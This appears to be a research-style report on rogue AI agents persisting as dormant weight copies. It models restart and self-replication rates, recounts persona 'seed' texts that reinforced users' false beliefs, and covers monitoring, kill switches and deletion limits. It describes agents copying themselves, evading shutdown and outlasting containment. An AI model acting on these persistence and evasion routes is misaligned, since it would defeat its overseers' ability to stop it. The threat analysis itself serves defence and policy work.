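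The evidence that the texts work is weaker. Lopez tried "a few" seeds, mostly or entirely on GPT-5, and got the right sort of persona about half the time. Lopez judged the results by impression and did not compare them with results from other mystical prompts. Lopez did not test spores, so the results do not show that a text can bring back a particular persona. A commenter reported doing this with models from several companies, although models that reason at length before answering soon dropped the role.

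Another commenter compared the texts to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. On this view, a seed contains little information and only triggers something the model could already do. If so, deleting seeds would achieve little, because people could easily find another trigger.

Lopez calls many of the personas parasites because they reinforced their users' false beliefs and got them to spread more such texts. One critic replied that the users may simply have believed they were helping a sentient being in trouble. Either way, the users took part willingly, and some would probably restart a model for the same reason.

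The activity declined noticeably in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to the withdrawal of GPT-4o. That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because OpenAI restored the model within days.

Lopez now also keeps these texts. The post recommends that AI companies leave such material out of their training data, but invites users to submit their personas to an encrypted archive. If funding allows, Lopez may run the archived personas together as a community.

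### Provocateurs, criminals, researchers and states

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT with goals that included destroying humanity and achieving global dominance. It ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that sent requests to OpenAI's models in a loop. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons, posted about the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and achieved nothing else. It was probably a joke or a publicity stunt. OpenAI could have cut off the agent's access to its models at any time, but nobody could cut off a prankster who had a capable agent's weights on a private computer.

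Criminals have a clearer motive, and some would probably restart a rogue agent if they thought they could profit from it. They were using Mirai's source code within three weeks of its leak.

Researchers restart models to find out why they misbehaved, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos 5. Professional work like this can go wrong, as work with stored influenza virus probably did before the 1977 pandemic.

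States also reuse software that others have released or lost control of. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early version of Llama, although Meta's licence forbade military use. The WannaCry ransomware, which the American and British governments attribute to North Korea, spread in 2017 using an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency.

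Somebody might also run a copy without knowing what it is. The people who moved banned image models to Hugging Face gave the files names such as "Test model", and anyone who downloaded a rogue agent's weights under a name like that would have little reason to be careful. As Wu notes, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This is only a loose precedent, because OpenAI knew which model was running.

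### How often someone would restart a copy

Suppose that *N* dormant copies of a rogue agent exist, and that in any year the chance of somebody restarting a particular copy is *r*. The chance that nobody restarts that copy in a year is 1 − *r*. For every copy to stay dormant for *T* years, this has to happen *N* × *T* times, so the chance is (1 − *r*)^(NT). When *r* is small, this is very nearly

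e^(−NrT)

The table uses an invented rate of 0.001 restarts per copy per year, over ten years.

| Copies | Average number of restarts in ten years | Chance of no restart in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Removing 90 per cent of the 1,000 copies would still leave a restart more likely than not. Removing 99 per cent would probably prevent one for a decade, but the chance of no restart over a century would be only 37 per cent.

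The formula assumes that nobody makes new copies and that *r* stays the same, although people may lose interest in an agent as it ages. It also assumes that every copy is equally likely to be restarted. Suppose instead that 990 of the 1,000 copies are on backups that nobody will ever open, and that ten enthusiasts each have a 10 per cent chance of running theirs in a given year. The average is still about one restart a year, but all of the risk comes from the enthusiasts' ten copies, so destroying the other 990 would not reduce it. A request to delete the agent would mostly reach cooperative holders, who were probably the least likely to run it, so removing 99 per cent of the copies could reduce the risk much less than the table suggests.

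The most doubtful assumption is that holders decide independently of one another. The GPT-4o protesters clearly influenced one another, and their posts surged after OpenAI announced the model's retirement. If a news story led many holders to restart their copies in the same week, the average number of restarts over a decade might be no higher. A decade with no restarts would be more likely, but investigators might have to deal with dozens at once.

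### When a restart becomes a population

A single restarted agent may crash, run out of money or get caught before it copies itself, so it may never grow into a population. Let *R* be the average number of successors each running copy produces before somebody stops it.

In a simple branching model, the next thing that happens to a running copy is either that it makes another copy, with probability R/(1 + R), or that somebody shuts it down, with probability 1/(1 + R). Let *q* be the chance that the line started by one copy eventually dies out. If the shutdown comes first, the line is over. If the copying comes first, there are two running copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². Therefore

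q = 1/(1 + R) + q² × R/(1 + R)

The two solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = 1/R. When *R* is 1 or less, the first applies and the line always dies out. When *R* is greater than 1, the second applies, so a single restart has a chance of 1 − 1/R of starting a lasting population. That chance is 9 per cent if *R* is 1.1, 50 per cent if it is 2 and 75 per cent if it is 4.

A restart can do harm even if the model and all its copies are certain to die out. When *R* is less than 1, each restart leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) running copies in total, including the first, or five copies if *R* is 0.8.

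The model treats *R* as constant and each copy's fate as independent of the others', but *R* would fall as agents ran out of vulnerable machines or as defenders learned to recognise the agents. Nobody has measured *R* outside a test network. The University of Toronto's AI worm must have had an *R* above 1 at first, but only against deliberately vulnerable machines.

The average number of restarts that lead to lasting populations is NrT(1 − 1/R). With 1,000 copies and an *R* of 2, the ten restarts expected in a decade would lead to five lasting populations on average, and the chance of none would be 0.7 per cent. Reducing *R* to 1.1 would raise that chance to 40 per cent. Destroying 82 per cent of the copies while *R* stayed at 2 would have the same effect. If *R* fell to 1 or below, no restart could lead to a lasting population, however many copies remained.

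### Fewer copies, fewer willing people or fewer successors

Destroying copies works best when only a few people hold them, as with recently stolen weights, and investigators can find the holders most likely to use them. If thousands of people already have the weights, investigators could destroy most copies and still miss those held by the people most likely to use them.

Fewer people will be willing to restart stored weights if they can get what they want more safely in another way. Anthropic's subscribers have little reason to look for Opus 3's weights while the company still runs the model for them. Nobody could offer the public a rogue agent in this way, but researchers could share one copy in an isolated laboratory, much as scientists test smallpox drugs at the two official repositories.

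This approach would do little to stop criminals or hostile states. Persuading everyone is also hard when a model has been popular. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, 0.1 per cent of users still chose it. That would be 190,000 people, based on Lopez's figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users in 2025.

Lowering *R* works whatever a person's motive for restarting a copy, and it also works when software restarts one or a new model gives rise to an unrelated rogue agent. Network operators can lower *R* by repairing flaws and stopping agents sooner, without knowing who holds the weights. They would have to keep it at or below 1 for as long as any usable copy existed, even if sympathetic people lent the agents computers to run on. A low *R* offers little protection against an agent that could do catastrophic damage before anyone stopped it. People have to prevent the first restart of such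 an agent, either by securing the copies or by dissuading those who hold them.

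## Old models and old malware: whether dormant copies become harmless with age

The chance that somebody restarts a stored rogue agent probably falls as the agent ages, because better AI comes out and software makers fix the flaws it exploited. If the chance falls fast enough, investigators who cannot find every copy may only have to wait. But some malware still spreads many years after software makers fixed the flaws it uses.

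### How quickly a stored model falls behind

A model's weights do not change in storage, so what it learned in training about software and websites goes out of date. The passwords in the agent's notes also expire. Network operators who have dealt with the agent before know what to look for, and they get newer AI, which may spot break-ins that their older tools would have missed.

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon grows in two years by a factor of

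2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100

A two-year-old copy would therefore manage tasks about a hundredth as long as the newest models could.

That assumes the current pace holds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019, which would put a two-year-old copy behind by a factor of only 11. The estimate depends more on the period measured than on the method. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A doubling time within 10 per cent of 3.6 months would give a two-year factor between about 67 and 170.

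### What the factor of 100 leaves out

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's test tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a computer can score. A rogue agent needs those skills to break into a server and install a model there. It would also need judgement, such as when to spend money or stay hidden, and models are weaker at that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and that its staff found none of the tests useful.

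A model with a short time horizon can still complete some longer tasks. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If an old model can reliably break into poorly maintained servers, it is still dangerous even if its average performance on other tasks is low.

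The same ratio also doesn't always mean the same difference in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

New models may also have a smaller lead over old ones in real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, models are improving more slowly at real work than on tests, so old copies are also falling behind more slowly at that work.

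The main limitation is that the factor of 100 compares old models with new ones. The old copy can still do everything it could do when it was stored, so it becomes harmless only if its targets improve their defences, and many do not. If it could rob a small company then, it can rob one with the same defences two years later.

### Worms from 2008 and 2017

Conficker is a worm that first appeared in November 2008. It spreads between Windows computers by exploiting a flaw in Windows, guessing weak passwords, and copying itself onto USB drives. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the month before, but many people never installed it.

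Older counts show that the Conficker worm declined slowly. Senki's *Conficker Working Group* records more than seven million infected systems in late October 2009. By then, defenders had taken over the web addresses from which the worm fetched its instructions, and its makers abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after that takeover.

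Those two counts imply that the number of infected machines halved about every two years. The halving time may be closer to three years, because early counts probably included some computers more than once. SecurityWeek later treated four million network addresses as about two million PCs. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports a higher figure, 2.5 million infections for 2017, but that is a security company's total for the year, not the number of machines infected at one time. If the decline continued at the same pace, tens of thousands of machines would still have Conficker in 2026.

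Some old malware infections are in important places. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) covers a Conficker infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany in 2016. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes what the security company Dragos now finds on the computers that control industrial equipment (operational technology, or OT). Conficker and Sality, a virus from 2003, are still spreading there, and it is not unusual to find 10 to 70 different old infections at one site. Dragos sells help with such infections and gives no worldwide count, so its cases show that this malware survives but not how common it is.

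Neglect is only part of the reason. A refinery may still depend on a control system from 2003 that runs Windows XP, and replacing it could cost millions. Some plants can stop for repairs only once or twice a year. Even after a successful clean-up, a contractor can bring the worm back on a laptop or USB drive.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. A researcher slowed it by registering a web address that the worm tries to reach before it encrypts anything. The worm stops if it reaches the address, but it can keep spreading on a network with no internet connection.

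WannaCry is still common enough to appear in routine statistics. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) counts 71,860 users whom the company's products protected from ransomware between April and June. WannaCry accounted for 7.14 per cent of them, or about 5,100 people, more than any other named family. Its share in the previous quarter was 5.87 per cent, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026). Kaspersky blocked these attacks, so the figures do not show how many computers WannaCry infected, but something was still sending it out nine years after the original outbreak.

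### Whether old agents would find such targets

Both worms have been running somewhere since their release, so nobody had to restart them. Their survival is evidence of how long weak targets last, but it doesn't show how often people revive old software.

A rogue agent would gain less from those targets than a worm does. A Windows XP computer in a refinery cannot run a large language model. At best, an agent could put its scaffolding there and send prompts to a model on another machine, as the University of Toronto's worm did with smart devices. Machines with specialised processors are newer, and their owners usually watch them more closely.

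That advantage may not last. A server with eight H100s is too valuable to neglect today, but in ten years some may be forgotten in university basements, still connected to the internet and years behind on security updates. These servers would suit an old agent built to run on H100s.

Outdated knowledge is also less of a handicap for an AI agent than for a conventional worm. Conficker can only use the methods its programmers gave it, whereas the Toronto worm could read about new flaws and attack them.

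### How old weights can gain ability

Running a given model gets cheaper as hardware improves. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. If rents fell at that rate, the two processors that cost at least $44,000 a year in the Palisade experiments would cost about $2,750 a year after a decade. The data predate the AI boom, and a shortage of processors could keep rents high for years. But a single enthusiast may eventually be able to afford to run a model that only a company can afford to run today.

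Better scaffolding can raise a model's performance without changing its weights. In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on real programming problems. It solved 1.3 per cent when it was only given relevant files, and 12.5 per cent when it could search and edit the code through a harness called SWE-agent. In Anthropic's experiments, notes left by earlier agents also helped.

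Further training can do more, as the jump in hacking skill from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. But few private holders of a rogue agent's weights could afford training on that scale.

People who could afford to improve an old model would usually do better to start from a newer one. Improving old weights therefore matters mainly when someone wants a particular agent back, or when the old model has an ability that no newer public model has.

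### Drives, file formats and downloads

Neglected drives often take a long time to fail. The storage company Iron Mountain reported in 2024 that about a fifth of the 1990s hard drives it received from music archives were unreadable. If drives failed at a constant rate, losing a fifth in 25 to 30 years would mean a half-life of around 80 years. These were mostly drives that someone had thought worth storing, so a drive in a hot attic may do worse. Solid-state drives are less dependable without power. The industry standard requires a worn-out consumer drive to keep its data for only one year when unplugged, though a newer one should last much longer.

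Software changes faster than hardware wears out. In August 2023 llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, adopted a new file format and dropped support for the old one. Users had to convert their files or keep an old version of the program. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 earlier models when it changed its tests. Some of the others were no longer public, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffolding that lets a model use tools.

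None of this makes a file permanently unusable, because anyone with the weights and a description of the model can write a new program to run it. AI agents are increasingly good at this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, installed Qwen models on unfamiliar servers. Newer AI therefore makes old weights easier to run, although it also gives people less reason to use them.

Old models also remain easy to get. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and Hugging Face still recorded millions of downloads a month in 2025. Many of these probably came from automated software tests and from students who wanted a small example, so they are weak evidence of demand for old models as agents. GPT-4o is better evidence of how interest fades. Less than two years after its release, very few ChatGPT users still chose it, although some campaigned to keep it available.

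### The arithmetic of a falling restart rate

Suppose again that 1,000 dormant copies exist and that each has a chance of 0.001 a year of being the one somebody restarts. If that rate never changes, a restart is certain to happen sooner or later. If it falls steadily, the average number of restarts over all future time is finite:

Nr₀ ÷ k

Here N is the number of copies, r₀ is the initial restart rate, and k is the speed of the decline, which equals 0.69 divided by the time the rate takes to halve. If the rate halves every year, the total is 1,000 × 0.001 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.4 restarts. The chance that no copy is ever restarted is e^(−1.44), or 24 per cent.

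| Time for the restart rate to halve | Average number of restarts, ever | Chance of no restart, ever |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 | 49% |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 24% |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 6% |
| 5 years | 7.2 | 0.07% |
| Never | No limit | 0% |

Nobody has measured how fast the rate would fall for a rogue agent, so the table shows only how much depends on it.

Most of the danger comes early. When the restart rate halves every year, half of the expected restarts happen in the first year and seven-eighths in the first three. If investigators destroyed 900 of the 1,000 copies on the first day, the chance of no restart would rise from 24 to 87 per cent, but if they took three years, it would rise only to 28 per cent. A slow search may therefore achieve little more than waiting.

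The formula also assumes that the rate keeps falling towards zero. If ten of the copies belonged to people whose interest never faded, those ten alone would produce a restart about once a century, so a restart would again be certain in the long run. The rate can also rise if weak targets become more common, as they did for Mirai's descendants.

Age could also reduce the number of successors each running copy produces, which would make later restarts less likely to start a lasting population.

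### Why ageing does not stop new rogue agents

Waiting is a reasonable plan for a lineage that few people want, that depends on flaws people are repairing, and that could do only limited harm if it came back. It is a poor plan for an agent that can keep running on targets nobody repairs, or for one that could cause a catastrophe on its first restart, because even a 1 per cent chance of that might be too high.

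Ageing does even less about reseeding, because new releases replace the copies that become obsolete. Suppose people download 1,000 copies of new open-weight models every year. Each starts with a chance of 0.001 a year that somebody turns it into a rogue agent, and this chance halves with every year of the copy's age. A one-year-old copy is then half as dangerous as a new one and can count as half a copy. The effective stock, S, changes at the rate

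dS/dt = A − kS

where A is the number of copies added each year. The stock settles when additions balance the decline, at S = A ÷ k. In this example that is 1,000 ÷ 0.69, or about 1,440 copies, which would produce about 1.4 new rogue agents a year. A single batch of 1,000 copies would produce 1.4 in all.

Deleting every copy on one day would help only briefly. The effective stock would return to half its usual level within a year and to seven-eighths within three years. It would fall to zero only if additions stopped, and even then the decline would be gradual.

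Stopping new releases would also make existing copies become outdated more slowly. Old open-weight models lose their appeal largely because better ones replace them. After a halt, the last models released would remain the best anyone could download, so people would have less reason to give them up. Those copies would become less dangerous only as fast as defenders fixed flaws and improved their own tools.

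## Proposals for removing every copy or making copies unusable

Stored copies could take years to become outdated, and a capable rogue agent might do great harm in the meantime. Researchers have so far looked for ways to attack rogue agents directly, delete their files, or stop anyone from running them. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on running agents | Effect on dormant copies | Effect on new open-weight models |
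|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Might destroy many of their computers | Many would probably survive | Halts releases until industry recovers |
| Global internet shutdown | Makes it hard to spread and coordinate | None | Developers could distribute them only on disks |
| Software that hunts rogue agents | Deletes them wherever it can get in | Deletes those on disks it can reach | None |
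| Fingerprint matching by hosting sites | Makes it harder to download weights | Removes exact copies from participating sites | None until someone lists them |
| Licences for AI chips | Stops them on licensed chips | Makes them harder to run | Makes them harder to run without permission |

### Emergency switches

AI companies are building emergency switches for their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of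 the attacks in all ten tests, but it missed 20 of them every time.

These switches cost little compared with the other proposals and could stop an agent early. But they work only on computers the company controls, so they can't stop an agent whose weights are running elsewhere.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about that later stage. In four sessions, participants played senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so a government would have to identify the attacker before choosing one.

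### Vermeer's three options

Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, was published by the American research organisation RAND and covers electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse of up to 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. At that strength, a one-centimetre wire would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which would leave 50 volts in the same wire, and large data centres may be shielded at least as well. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so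 covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

Vermeer concedes that nobody can know how well electromagnetic pulses would work without trying them. They would also wreck power grids, leaving hospitals without electricity, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Many dormant copies would probably survive, because an unplugged drive has no long cable to pick up the pulse. Vermeer warns that if the AI could then recover from backups, people would have destroyed the computers they needed to fight it.

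Governments could try to shut down the internet in several ways. Networks exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and most of the internet would become unreachable if the largest network companies withdrew these announcements together. To arrange this, the United States would need to control nearly all those companies, most of which are probably based abroad. It might be easier to shut down the top level of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run this level have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable agent could use numerical addresses directly.

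Cutting the physical connections would be even harder, because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

Even a successful internet shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the rogue AI, in Vermeer's words. Agents could keep running on the machines they already occupied, and dormant copies would remain intact. An agent that had lost its weights could not download them again from a public library until the internet came back. People would have to search for the agents without the internet, while banks, emergency services and factories struggled to operate.

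Vermeer considers specialised AI somewhat more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative. One version, called digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue agents need. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find the agents and delete them. It would need enough freedom to defeat an adaptive opponent, yet people would have to keep it under control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. Its main advantage is that a government could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue agents might have to gather computing power from scattered machines.

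A hunter/killer AI could not delete weights on an unplugged drive, so a rogue agent might return, as the Emotet malware did after police deleted it from infected computers in 2021. If the rogue agent ran on an unmodified public model, the hunter would also have to tell the agent's files from those of thousands of ordinary users, or delete them all.

### What has to follow containment

Gruetzemacher treats measures such as an internet shutdown as only the first stage of a response, containment, which stops agents from operating freely by cutting off the computers, networks or power they need. The second stage, neutralisation, removes the threat before people restore those services. If the authorities skip this stage, surviving agents and hidden copies can start again. Gruetzemacher would save hunting software for the second stage because such software cannot quickly cut off an agent's computers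 or electricity.

Gruetzemacher expects the most severe containment measures, such as shutting down power and production, to harm billions of people by disrupting supplies of food, water and medical care. The proposed rule is to use a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. Suspicion alone that a dormant copy exists would seldom justify the most severe measures.

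If neutralisation fails, the authorities could leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. They might restore electricity, for example, but keep networks and household devices disconnected. This would not count as eradication in the Dahlem sense, because the restrictions would have to continue. The other fallback is to replace all the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks this would almost certainly eliminate the threat, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the incident had nearly destroyed civilisation.

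Replacing the network may not remove every copy. People would want their old records and programs back, and someone could bring a dormant copy into the new network on a backup drive. Gruetzemacher also doesn't explain how governments would detect an incident, confirm it and coordinate across borders, although agents could easily spread to many countries.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

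Suppose a company agrees to delete a dangerous model and invites inspectors from a rival country to check. According to Barnett, the inspectors could not be sure that every copy was gone, even if the company had been honest.

Anyone trying to remove every copy would first need to know how many there were. Training alone creates many, and any of these could have been transferred elsewhere. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which can be sent in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

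Tamper-proof records of all copying would help, but they might miss theft by attackers who use physical traces, such as a chip's power use, which can sometimes reveal what the chip is processing. The developer has the hardware, so it could do this more easily than an outsider. Inspectors who started watching only after the model was found to be dangerous would also have missed any earlier copying. They might find a hidden copy, but finding none would not prove that none existed.

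Better cryptography cannot prove that every copy of an ordinary file has been deleted. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) points out that somebody can always copy ordinary data before deleting it. The paper's own scheme lets a person prove deletion, but only because it stores the data in quantum states, which in general cannot be copied. Model weights are stored as ordinary data, so the scheme does not work for them.

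A more limited proof is possible if the inspector knows how much memory a device has. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) calls this a proof of secure erasure. In a simple version, the inspector fills a one-terabyte drive with a terabyte of random data, then asks for all of it back. If the drive returns the data and has no other storage, its old contents must be gone. The test could confirm that a company had wiped a particular drive, but not that it had no other drives.

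Some researchers instead try to verify which model is in use. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a device's answers come from an approved version of a model, from which the developer has removed certain information. It does not cover physically deleting the earlier weights. Barnett also focuses on controlling computers instead of deleting files, and would rather prevent a dangerous model from being trained than try to contain it afterwards.

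### Removing files from public sites

Hosting sites can remove the copies that are easiest to find. Civitai, which banned models of real people in 2025, keeps a list of fingerprints (checksums) of models made to produce images of child sexual abuse, blocks uploads that match it, and searches its existing collection for matches every day. In *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Portnoff (2025) gives Civitai's own count of 183 such models removed since April 2024. A second company, Invoke, checks uploads against a list kept by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, but had never received one that matched.

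Any change to a file alters its fingerprint, so exact matching misses even the compressed versions that people make for ordinary reasons. Fingerprints can also help people find banned files. According to 404 Media, the website that tracks new copies of models banned by Civitai lets anyone search by fingerprint.

Sites could also use approximate fingerprints, which work much like the tests for tracing a model's ancestry. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a fingerprint based on how models internally represent refusing a request, using 76 models that had been compressed, retrained or otherwise modified. The fingerprint was weaker for models with parts removed and for those trained on another model's output. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy retraining weakened some older fingerprints, but its own fingerprint still matched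 the retrained versions of one Llama model almost perfectly.

Approximate matching also produces false alarms. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025), a paper on image-recognition networks, reports that its method detected over 98 per cent of pirated models and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of non-pirated ones.

Even after a perfect match, a site might hesitate to remove a popular model. People download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

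### Building safeguards into the weights

Developers could instead try to publish weights that are hard to misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the model developer Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describe how this might work in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They would release low-risk models in full, restrict or delay riskier ones, and suspend the release of any that crossed a red line.

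Some researchers are trying to build safeguards so deeply into a model that removing them would take almost as much work as retraining it, but this has proved difficult. Attackers have needed as few as ten unrelated training examples to defeat leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training works better, because further training cannot bring back what the model never learned. But an agent with internet access could look up the missing information, much as the University of Toronto's worm read about new security flaws.

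Open release makes shutdown harder as a countermeasure, because a developer cannot switch off other people's computers as OpenAI switched off its own in July. Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Direct evidence is lacking because no rogue population exists.

### Controlling the chips instead of the files

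A stored copy of an AI cannot do anything unless a computer runs it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. Investigators would not have to find dormant copies, and the controls would apply equally to an old rogue agent and to one based on a newly released model.

Barnett proposes gathering all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking new chips from the few factories that make them. Each new chip would have to confirm its location to work. People could keep using existing models. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor small groups of chips, either to detect forbidden uses or to ensure they ran only approved models. Barnett fears this could be prohibitively difficult.

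Many chips already in circulation lack licensing controls, and smuggled ones may leave no record. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips. Axios adds that existing versions of the licensing technology would need strengthening against determined attackers, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in every advanced chip.

Better training methods would also weaken the controls. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 processors to train today, the number needed to train an equally capable one would fall to eight of the same kind in about six and a half years at the slower rate, and in less than two years at the faster rate.

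Small models are the largest gap, because some can run on a single processor or a group of television boxes. Governments would have to license ordinary household devices or monitor what people do on them to stop every such model. Controls limited to data centres would miss these models but could still restrict the largest ones, which are probably the most dangerous.

Even limited controls would require considerable surveillance. Inspectors might see confidential business or military work, and Barnett expects some governments to refuse them entry. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records could replace some inspections. The START treaties are a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But chips are smaller than missiles and have many more civilian uses, so inspectors would have far more to check.

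The controls would also concentrate power. To keep chips easy to track, Barnett suggests selling fewer of them directly to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent computing time from large cloud companies. Those companies, and the governments that regulate them, would have more say over who can use advanced AI, which many supporters of open models want to avoid. A government that could switch off a rogue agent's chips could also switch off those of a political opponent or another country. Splitting licensing authority among several countries would make such abuse harder but could slow the response to an emergency.
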